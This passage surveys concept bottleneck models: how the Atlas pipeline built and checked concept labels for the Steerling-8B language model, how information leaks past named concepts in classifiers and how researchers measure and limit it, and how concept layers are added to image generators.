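For a text generator, the list of concepts has to cover almost anything people write about. Before training Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues looked for an existing concept library and found none that suited them. One had 40,000 entries, but they were single words, which can't express a topic like "ranked-choice ballot counting". Others covered a narrow task, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. So the team built Atlas, a pipeline that produces both the library and the labels.

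Madsen and colleagues started with 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. They cut these into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, usually ending a chunk once it reached 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk. One passage about catching rare Pokémon got tags for its subject ("gaming", "shiny-mechanics"), purpose ("how-to"), tone ("neutral") and minor details ("random-generation"). Madsen and colleagues preferred too many tags to too few at this stage, because they could merge duplicates later but couldn't recover a topic the model hadn't tagged. The model produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

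The next stage merges the tags into concepts:

- An embedding model turns each tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should land in the same one.
- Mistral-Small grades how well the tags in each group belong together. About 17,000 groups fail.
- For each of the remaining 63,000 or so, Mistral-Small reads 50 to 100 tags and writes a short name and a one-sentence description.
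- Several rounds of merging combine concepts that mean nearly the same thing.

Madsen and colleagues report a final library of 33,732 concepts. About 33,606 came from merged tags, and the rest came from fixed lists that they wrote separately: roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters related to alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the library and medicine for 8%, which reflects the documents they sampled.

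At this point only the sampled chunks had labels, and the full corpus has about 11 billion chunks. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained an annotator, a smaller model that reads a chunk and predicts its concepts. It has a text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, followed by a layer that compares the encoder's output with a vector for each concept. They trained it on 2.3 million chunks, chosen so that rare concepts would appear often enough to learn, and then ran it on the whole corpus. Steerling-8B's training loss uses the annotator's predictions as concept labels.

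### Why the annotator's accuracy is hard to measure

The annotator's training data lists the concepts each chunk contains but not the ones it lacks. A missing "fishing" tag can therefore mean either that the chunk has nothing to do with fishing or that Mistral-Small missed the concept.

Suppose a chunk is tagged with ten concepts, and the annotator predicts twelve, eight of which are among the tags. Its measured precision, the share of predictions that are correct, is 8/12, or 67%. But if three of the other four concepts are in the text, the true precision is 11/12, or 92%. Those three correct predictions were counted as errors because the tagger missed them. Recall, the share of the concepts in the text that the annotator finds, has a similar problem, because nobody knows how many concepts the tagger missed.

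Madsen and colleagues train the annotator with a loss designed for positive-only labels, which discourages overconfident predictions on unlabelled concepts without treating all of them as absent. They use precision and recall only to compare training runs. Uncertainty about the unlabelled concepts still affects Steerling-8B, because its own training loss counts any concept missing from a chunk's labels as absent.

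### What the quality checks found

Madsen and colleagues report the relevance of the labels rather than their accuracy. Given a chunk of text and its proposed concepts, Mistral-Small rates each concept from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text).

| What the judge rated | Pairs rated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 |
| Concepts assigned through the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 |
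| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 |

Only the last row describes the kind of label that Steerling-8B learned from. On the judge's scale, 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means a tangential connection or passing mention, so a typical predicted concept is related to its chunk but isn't its main topic. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, and 95.5% of chunks have an average rating of at least 2. This test is lenient, since a chunk passes even if its three concepts score 4, 1 and 1.

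The judge is the same model that wrote the tags, graded the clusters and named the concepts, so it may be biased toward accepting its own errors. Human raters scored small matched samples of tags and merged concepts about 0.4 points higher than the judge did, which is some evidence against this bias. But the check on the annotator's predictions has no human ratings. It also covers only the concepts that the annotator proposed, so it can't show which ones the annotator missed.

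Madsen and colleagues ran a separate study to see whether people recognise the concepts at all. A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, and a language-model judge might well approve it. So they gave people only the words most characteristic of each concept, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

A word that makes up 1% of the text labelled with a concept and 0.02% of all text has a lift of 50.

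In the first phase, nine annotators saw such lists for 100 concepts, wrote a name for each, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Across 303 responses, annotators found a recognisable concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55%, a borderline one in 27%, and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. Agreement between annotators was moderate. For about half the concepts, everyone agreed on whether the list was coherent.

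In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Machine-written name from Atlas | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did better than the human ones, and the gap was larger for concepts whose word lists people had found clearer. This is good evidence against Mistral-Small having merely invented plausible names, because invented names should not fit better when the evidence is clearer. However, similar but wrong names scored 2.72, as people often found them partly acceptable. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a name points to the right area than that it identifies the exact concept.

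These results measure how well the naming process works on average, so they can't establish that any one concept is labeled correctly. The second phase covered 0.1% of the library. The first phase drew ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest combined. Science therefore made up a tenth of the sample but 38% of the library, so the 55% figure may not hold for the library as a whole.

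The annotators also never saw the chunks. The name "state elections" could be excellent even if the label had been applied to thousands of passages about something else, or was missing from thousands where it belongs. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of chunks with and without the label. At 100 chunks per concept, checking the whole library would take 3.4 million readings, nearly as many judgements as the original annotation of the bird photographs.

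### What the annotation costs in compute

Running text through a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the 1.24 trillion tokens of Steerling-8B's main training run and an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, that gives

$$2 \times (0.6 \times 10^9) \times (1.24 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}.$$

The main training run took about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so annotating its text added about 2% to the compute. Madsen and colleagues put the full annotated corpus at 1.5 trillion tokens, which raises the figure to 2.4%.

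The initial tagging adds to this. At about 200 tokens per chunk, reading 44 million chunks with a 24-billion-parameter model takes around $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or another 0.6%. The instructions in each prompt and the tags the model writes could make that several times larger, and the clustering and judging add more. The total is still probably a few per cent of the main run.

Using a small annotator keeps the amount of computation down. If Madsen and colleagues had run the 24-billion-parameter tagger on the entire training text, it would have taken about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, nearly four-fifths as many as training Steerling-8B. The computation needed for annotation depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model that learns from it, so a model ten times larger could use the same labels with about a tenth as much annotation computation relative to training.

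## How unnamed information gets past the concepts

Even with accurate labels, a concept value can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. For example, a "bone spurs" value can also reveal whether the gap in the joint has narrowed. A model can leak and still score perfectly on every concept because the usual test rounds each value to yes or no, which discards the digits that hold the extra information.

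### A second fact in the decimals

Take an invented knee model whose concept list contains only bone spurs. The true grade also depends on narrowing: spurs add 2 and narrowing adds 1. Suppose the four possible combinations are equally common, and compare two ways of filling in the "spurs" value:

| X-ray shows | Clean value | Leaky value | True grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
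| Narrowing only | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spurs only | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Both signs | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With clean values, the last stage receives no information about narrowing. Its best predictions are 0.5 for knees without spurs and 2.5 for knees with them, so the squared error is 0.25 on every x-ray. With leaky values, a small network can map each of the four values to the right grade, and the task loss falls to zero. The average concept loss rises only to 0.005, because two of the four values are off by 0.1.

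With a weight $\lambda = 1$ on the concept loss, the joint loss is 0.25 for the clean values and 0.005 for the leaky ones, so training favours the leak. The clean values have the lower joint loss only if $\lambda$ is above 50. Even then, the model could use 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, which would carry the same information with a hundredth of the concept loss and raise the threshold to 5,000.

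The leaky values are all correct when rounded to yes or no. But suppose a radiologist looks at the knee that has only spurs, reads the 0.9 as 90% confidence, and raises it to 1 because the spurs are clearly there. The grade then changes from 2, which was correct, to 3.

### The first demonstrations

Koh and colleagues noticed in 2020 that models with a low $\lambda$ responded badly to correction. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for the cause in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by training knee models on a single concept at a time. One concept alone should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the true concept labels. The table gives root mean square errors, so lower is better.

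| Source of the grade | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. Its best single-concept version matched the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues reported for an ordinary network with no bottleneck. Much of the network's information about the grade must have passed through that one concept's value.

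Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. Its last stage is trained on true labels, so it cannot adapt to extra information in the predicted values.

They also drew saliency maps, which estimate which pixels a concept value depends on. In both joint and independent models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers acknowledge that the maps may be at fault. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead check a concept's location by generating versions of an image with the concept strengthened or weakened and marking the pixels that change.

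Sequential training also leaks, even though the concept part is finished before training on the task begins. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concept labels were now "no" for every image, so a classifier using the labels could do no better than guess, but one using the predicted concept values got 69% right.

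Unnamed information gets through because a predicted value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its value is usually a little higher. The last stage can use such differences because they preserve part of the layout of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues got the same effect from random, meaningless concepts, and it grew as they added more.

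Another of their experiments removed a concept that the task needed. Each example was built from three independent numbers, the concepts recorded whether each number was positive, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were. Given the true labels for only two concepts, either answer is equally likely in half the cases. This limits the AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, to 0.875. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Information about the third concept had leaked into the model's values for the other two, each of which predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

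### Concepts that mean nothing

Leakage becomes total when both steps of a model are linear, as they are in many models built on an already trained network. These models compute the concept values as $W_c z$, where $z$ is the network's internal vector for the image, and the answer as $W_f W_c z$. Tapli and colleagues point out that because $W_f W_c$ is itself a matrix, such a model can behave as a single linear classifier on $z$, whatever its concepts are called. This explains why random strings worked so well as concepts in their experiments, and why terms from Roman law worked just as well for classifying photographs.

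Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how quickly this happens. Suppose $z$ has $d$ dimensions, a concept layer computes $k$ values from it with random weights, and an ordinary linear classifier computes a score from $z$ with weights $w$. A linear last step can reproduce that score from the random values with an expected squared error of at most

$$\sigma^2_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d,$$

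where $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $z$ in any direction. If the network produces 512 numbers per image, 512 random concepts lose nothing. High accuracy from a long concept list is then no evidence that the concepts matter.

Tapli and colleagues broke the linear chain by adding a non-linear function to the step that computes the concepts. Accuracy with random strings fell by roughly 25 points on the 100-category task but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. Models with sensible concepts also became less accurate. To recover some of the loss, the researchers trained the last step to imitate a linear classifier that uses the whole internal vector, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. They caution that this could bring leakage back.

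Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts can influence each category. If $n_i$ concepts have a non-zero weight in the last step for category $i$, the number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average over all $C$ categories:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_C}{C}.$$

They recommend a limit of five, which a person can check. Their own model, VLG-CBM, also has better-grounded labels than its predecessors. A language model proposes the concepts, and then an object detector tries to draw a box around each one in the training images. Concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music", drop out. This table compares accuracy at a limit of five:

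| Task and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit separates real concepts from random ones in the first three rows. In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. Training a network on birds arranges its vectors by species, so a few random directions are probably enough to tell most species apart. The limit is therefore a weaker safeguard when the network has already been trained on the task, which is usually the case when someone wants to explain an existing network.

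The researchers also tested the common practice of building a model with many concepts and displaying only the top five. They deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species and measured what percentage of predictions changed. It was 49% for the label-free model, 81% and 98% for two other earlier methods, and 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which was trained under the limit. A top-five list from an unrestricted model can therefore leave out much of what determines its predictions.

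### Penalising the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) raises a more general objection. Training a variable to predict a concept ensures that it contains the concept, but does not stop it from containing other information. In the extreme case, the variable for "bone spurs" could encode the entire x-ray and still predict spurs perfectly.

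Their remedy is the minimal concept bottleneck model. Let $z_j$ be the internal number from which the model predicts concept $j$. The aim is to minimise $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that $z_j$ gives about the input once the concept label is known. This can't be computed directly, so the researchers add a third term to the usual two losses:

$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x) \,\|\, q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

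The new term measures how far the distribution of $z_j$ for a particular image lies from one that depends only on the concept label. For yes-or-no concepts, it reduces to a squared distance from a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the model adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each $z_j$. Without this noise, the model could shrink its deviations until the penalty was negligible, as the knee model could by moving from 0.1 to 0.01. With noise, smaller deviations are also harder to detect.

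The fixed targets also determine the value to enter in a correction. Koh and colleagues had to choose percentiles of past scores, whereas the value for a minimal model is 3 or −3.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues hid some of the known facts about each image from the model. They then measured how much the model's internal values reduced the uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the concept labels revealed. On MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects on a robot arm, the task was to name the object's shape using concepts that carry little information about shape. On bird images, the model was given 12 of the 27 groups of attributes.

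| Model | MPI3D: hidden facts revealed | MPI3D: task accuracy | Birds: hidden facts revealed | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

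The MPI3D results strongly support the argument. When the penalty removes the hidden facts, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 24.9%, so nearly all of the standard model's success came from information outside its concepts. The evidence on birds is weaker because the figures for hidden facts vary by about one point in either direction, so the ranges for the standard and minimal models overlap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, even the strong penalty reduced the figure for hidden facts only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that hidden facts remain difficult to remove completely on varied images.

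Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds under the strong penalty. Correcting concepts improved minimal models with a weak or medium penalty the most, especially when some concepts were left uncorrected. Standard models sometimes got worse after several concepts were corrected.

### Two scores for leakage

Labels for what the concept list leaves out are available only in experiments, so *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) compares each predicted concept value with that concept's label. It uses two quantities from information theory: the entropy $H(y)$, which is the uncertainty about $y$, and the mutual information $I(c, y)$, which is how much knowing $c$ reduces that uncertainty.

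The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is the extra information that the predicted value $\hat{c}_i$ gives about the answer, compared with the true label $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for what two concepts reveal about each other:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; R(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\}, \qquad R(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

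CTL and ICL both run from 0 to 1, and a model's score is the average over its concepts for CTL or its pairs of concepts for ICL. In the invented knee model, four equally common grades have an entropy of 2 bits. The true spurs label supplies 1 bit and the leaky spurs value supplies both bits, so CTL is $2/2 - 1/2 = 0.5$. If narrowing were a second concept with clean values, the leaky spurs value would reveal it completely, even though the two signs are unrelated. ICL between them would be $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1} - 0 \approx 0.71$.

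Parisini and colleagues show why ordinary accuracy isn't enough by comparing pairs of models that score almost the same. On an artificial dataset, both models in one pair were about 99% accurate on the concepts and the task. When every concept was set to its true value, one model was as accurate as a last stage trained on true labels, and the other was 30 points worse. The worse model had higher CTL and ICL.

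Across eight test settings, the correlation with this shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An earlier measure did worse in most settings and had no correlation with the shortfall on skin images. The researchers call their scores strongly predictive, which is fair for most of the artificial data. But CTL's correlation of 0.72 on bird photographs accounts for only about half of the variation between models, and its correlation of 0.49 on skin images accounts for about a quarter. So the scores are useful for comparing versions of a model, but they can't replace testing the effect of corrections.

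A low leakage score can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs, with one training run each. An energy-based model scored 0.0017 for CTL and zero for ICL, while a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and 0.0124. The energy-based model had almost no leakage in its concept values because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from those values.

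### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to test four causes:

- Weak concept supervision. Leakage falls as $\lambda$ rises, but levels off above zero. If $\lambda$ is too high, the task may be poorly learned and leakage can rise again.
- Concept values with too much room. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, while a probability can hold more and a logit more still. Logit models leaked more than probability models even at their best settings.
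- Missing concepts. Models trained on shortened concept lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A last stage that is too simple. When the answer depended on combinations of concepts, a linear last stage couldn't compute it from clean values, and the missing calculation moved into the concept values. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause is a problem for anyone who chooses a linear last step for its readable explanations. If bone spurs matter more when the joint has also narrowed, a linear model can represent this only by changing what its "spurs" value means. The sum is still easy to read, but that value describes the spurs less accurately.

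Missing concepts are harder to fix than the other causes because somebody has to identify and label them. Parisini and colleagues measured how much they matter by training last stages only on true concept labels. Accuracy was 100% with all 112 bird concepts and 83.6% with 22 of them. On skin images, cutting the concepts from 18 to 10 lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 84.0%. A model that scores higher with the same reduced set must be getting information from something other than those concepts.

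### Giving each concept a vector

Some designs let the extra information in on purpose. Concept embedding models, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2022, replace the single number for each concept with a vector. For each image and each concept $i$, the model computes two vectors, $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ for "absent", and uses them to predict the probability $\hat{c}_i$ that the concept is present. The last stage receives the mixture

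$$\mathbf{c}_i^w = \hat{c}_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{c}_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^-.$$

A person corrects a concept by setting $\hat{c}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the model computes both vectors from the image, and the concept loss applies only to $\hat{c}_i$, so each vector can carry any information about the image.

This recovers nearly all the accuracy that a short concept list would lose. Parisini and colleagues report that, in the original work, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. They read this as evidence that the named concepts contribute little to the model's success. In their own experiments, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors held about the answer and had no clear relation to concept accuracy. In the MPI3D test by Almudévar and colleagues, the vectors revealed 43.2% of the hidden information,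 more than the 35.0% revealed by an ordinary network with no concepts.

Stronger concept supervision does not help as it does in a standard model. When Parisini and colleagues increased it, each vector became more predictive of its own concept, but also of the others. The extra information disappeared from the probabilities that a user sees but remained in the vectors that the last stage uses. If the vector for "wing colour" also contains the beak shape, it is hard to maintain, as Gao and colleagues do in their survey, that the design preserves a distinct attribution for each concept.

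Better predictions after a user corrects the concepts are weak evidence that these models rely only on the named concepts. To make the models respond to corrections, their designers randomly replace predicted concepts with true ones during training. The model can then lower its loss by putting more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. If an x-ray shows spurs, the "present" vector would contain a strong hint about the grade and the "absent" vector a weaker one. A doctor who correctly selects "present" would make the model's predicted grade more accurate, but partly because the model would now use the vector with the stronger hint.

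Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in a bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not in the other three they tested. They suggest it may help explain why concept embedding models trained in this way respond so well to corrections, but they have not established this.

### Side channels

With a side channel, the concept values stay plain numbers and the model computes its answer as $f(\hat{c}, z)$, where $z$ is an unlabelled vector computed from the input. In principle, $z$ can carry the information that the named concepts leave out, so that this information needn't distort them. The accuracy gain can be large, as it was for the post-hoc model on CIFAR-100.

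Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether the missing information goes into a space provided for it. In their three-number task, they gave the two-concept model one extra unlabelled value, exactly enough room for the missing concept. Across repeated training runs, the extra value did not reliably capture that concept and sometimes held information about the two named ones. The named values also continued to leak. The training loss did not specify which information belonged where.

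Later designs add such an instruction. CB-LLM, a language model with a concept layer and a side channel, uses adversarial training, which Gao and colleagues describe as removing concept-related information from the side channel. Generally, in this kind of training, one network learns to recover the concepts from the side channel while the main model learns to prevent it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, penalise any reliance on the side channel.

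Removing concept information from the channel gives a user who deletes "bone spurs" a better chance of deleting its whole influence. It does not limit how much of the answer comes from unnamed information. Penalising reliance on the channel limits that share, but lowers accuracy wherever the concepts are incomplete.

### Closing the leak, and what it costs

The strictest way to prevent leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the last stage uses it. Parisini and colleagues combine this with independent training and find leakage scores close to zero on every dataset. The last stage then receives no decimals that could carry extra information, and it has been trained only on true concept labels.

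The loss in accuracy depends on how complete the concepts are. Almudévar and colleagues tested two designs that pass rounded or sampled concepts to the last stage. On MPI3D, both scored 24.2%, against 99.9% for a standard model. On birds, they scored 75.5% and 73.5%, against 77.6%. Even without rounding, independent training gave lower accuracy than joint training in the original bird experiment.

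Rounding also can't make a bad concept list meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Ten such values can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image. Each value can match its definition exactly, and so count as free of leakage, even if the definition means nothing to a person.

Comparing task performance with rounded and unrounded values can still serve as a warning. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the task gets much easier with unrounded values, the concepts may be irrelevant or need refining with an expert's help.

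Another approach, concept whitening (2020), tries to keep the concepts separate by removing correlations between internal dimensions during training. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to digits and could still predict each of three concepts from every dimension they examined. Two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $a^2$ is zero, although $a$ determines $a^2$.

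A stricter penalty on mutual information would catch such cases, and Mahinpei and colleagues recommend one if the concepts are independent, but often they are not. Birds with black wings tend to have black tails, and a penalty that made the two values independent would remove this real correlation. ICL, as a measure, avoids this problem because it subtracts the dependence already present in the labels.

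### An incomplete list or a leaky model

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, whereas all of these remedies treat it as a fault. For example, a classifier needs information about scales to recognise reptiles, so a strict bottleneck will make it fail if nobody labelled scales. Real concept lists nearly always have such gaps. Even a model without leakage can't fully explain the task when concepts are missing, so on this view it loses accuracy for little benefit.

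Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the word. The paper instead measures whether the concept predictions are accurate, whether the answers are accurate, and whether correcting the concepts improves the answers. It treats leakage as benign if all three still hold. To encourage benign leakage, training minimises the task loss with every concept set to its true value and the side channel left as computed from the input.

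Benign leakage is supposed to meet two conditions. Sufficiency means the side channel holds all the information in the input about the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation means information about a named concept stays in that concept's own value. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that these conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. For any amount of harm, there is a model that meets localisation exactly, comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and gets worse by at least that amount when someone corrects its concepts.

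Correcting a concept can make the knee model's score less accurate. Suppose the model tends to miss a certain kind of spur, and its side channel has learned to add 0.9 to the score in those cases. Without a correction, the score is 2.0, which is right. If a radiologist notices the spur and enters it, the concept adds another 0.9 and the score rises to 2.9. Both parts were useful, but the side channel had learned to compensate for the concept's mistake.

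Correcting only some of the concepts causes further trouble. A loss computed after every correction says nothing about the states in between, and with 112 concepts hardly anyone will correct them all. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever one more correct value increases the task loss. If $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the expected loss after correcting the set of concepts $S$, they want

$$\mathcal{R}_{S \cup \{i\}} - \mathcal{R}_S \le 0$$

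for every set $S$ and every concept $i$ outside it. They report that combining this penalty with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss greatly reduced harmful corrections and preserved accuracy. It can't rule them out, though. Ten concepts already allow 5,120 such single steps, and 112 allow far too many to check.

Even if a model passed every check, part of the dispute would remain. The condition concerns whether corrections help on average, and in concept embedding models they can help even though the vectors carry a great deal of unnamed information. Parisini and colleagues want to be able to trace an answer to concepts that a person understands. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't record. If the model's "tumour grade" value also encodes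 a guess about this, a doctor can't see the guess and may change it by accident when she corrects the grade.

The two positions lead to different advice. Parisini and colleagues would first train several final stages, from linear to complex, on the true concept labels. If none is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model with that data. Espinosa Zarlenga would build the model anyway and train it so that its leakage is benign. The stricter advice is practical for a tumour classifier, because a hospital can refuse to use the model or pay for more labels. It would rule out almost all concept-based generators, because their concept lists are never complete.

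## Training image and protein generators with a concept layer

An image generator has to produce details that a classifier can ignore. A hundred or so attributes are nearly enough to identify a bird's species, so a classifier doesn't need most of its input, such as the branch, the sky or the angle of the head.

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If a generator had to compute all of them from eight yes-or-no concepts, such as "smiling" and "wavy hair", it could draw only 256 different faces. Forty concepts have about a trillion combinations, but two people who matched on all forty would still get the same face and background. Text has the same problem. Knowing that a sentence is about state elections makes "ballot" a more likely next word than "trout", but it doesn't determine whether the next word is "the" or "a". Letting concepts take fractional values wouldn't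 solve this properly, because it would encourage leakage, where the values carry information other than the concepts they are named for.

Concept-based generators therefore have a second, unlabelled part for everything the named concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues call this an unknown channel. It works much like a side channel in a classifier, but many classifiers remain usable without a side channel, while a generator produces poor output without its unknown channel.

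### Where the layer goes

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, built a concept layer that fits into three families of image generator:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. The concept layer is the first layer of the decoder.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random numbers into images, and a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. The concept layer supplies the generator's input. Concept labels belong to real images, so the researchers also had to add an encoder that turns a real image into something the layer can read.
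- A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. It uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a compact form and then expands it again. The concept layer comes just after the middle, where the form is most compact.

The concept layer's position determines how much of the image has to pass through it. In the VAE, everything the decoder receives passes through the layer. A standard U-Net has direct connections from its shrinking half to its expanding half that bypass the middle, so much of the image can reach a diffusion model's output without passing through the concept layer. For StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes high-resolution faces, Ismail and colleagues put the layer after the stage that prepares the random input, so that every later layer receives the concepts.

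The layer works like a concept embedding model, so each of the $k$ known concepts gets a vector, $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and these vectors can leak as they do in a classifier. Another small network computes $w_{k+1}$, the vector for the unknown concepts, and the rest of the generator receives all $k+1$ vectors joined end to end. A user steers the generator by overwriting a concept's predicted probability, which strengthens or weakens that concept inside the generator to change the output.

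Training minimises three losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}.$$

The task loss is whatever that kind of generator normally uses, and the concept loss penalizes wrong concept predictions. The third term, the orthogonality loss, is there to stop the unknown vector from duplicating the known ones. If it did, overwriting "smiling" would leave a second copy of the smile in place. For each image in a training batch $B$, the loss averages the size of the cosine between the unknown vector and each known one:

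$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j \in B} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \cos\!\big(w_i^{(j)}, w_{k+1}^{(j)}\big) \right|.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### How well steering worked

The main tests used the bird photographs and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained separate classifiers to detect each concept, with at least 98% accuracy on real images. For each concept, they took 1,000 generated images in which the classifier did not detect it, regenerated them with the concept switched on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. The baselines were the usual ways of conditioning each kind of generator on a label.

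| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, best baseline | 18.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion, best baseline | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| VAE, baseline | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

The concept layer scored higher than the baselines in every comparison, by a factor of nearly nine for the VAE on birds, and its scores fell only slightly when the number of face concepts rose from 8 to 40. But the best score was 25.6%, so even in that case about three in four attempts to switch on a concept failed. The baseline scores are also surprisingly low for widely used methods, and part of the lead may come from how the researchers set them up.

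The averages combine very different results for individual concepts. With the concept layer, the GAN succeeded 53.7% of the time for "male" but only 8.2% for "mouth open", where one of the baselines reached 13.5%. In a further test that changed several concepts at once, the GAN with the concept layer led when up to three were changed, but with five it scored 36.0%, compared with 55.0% for the same baseline.

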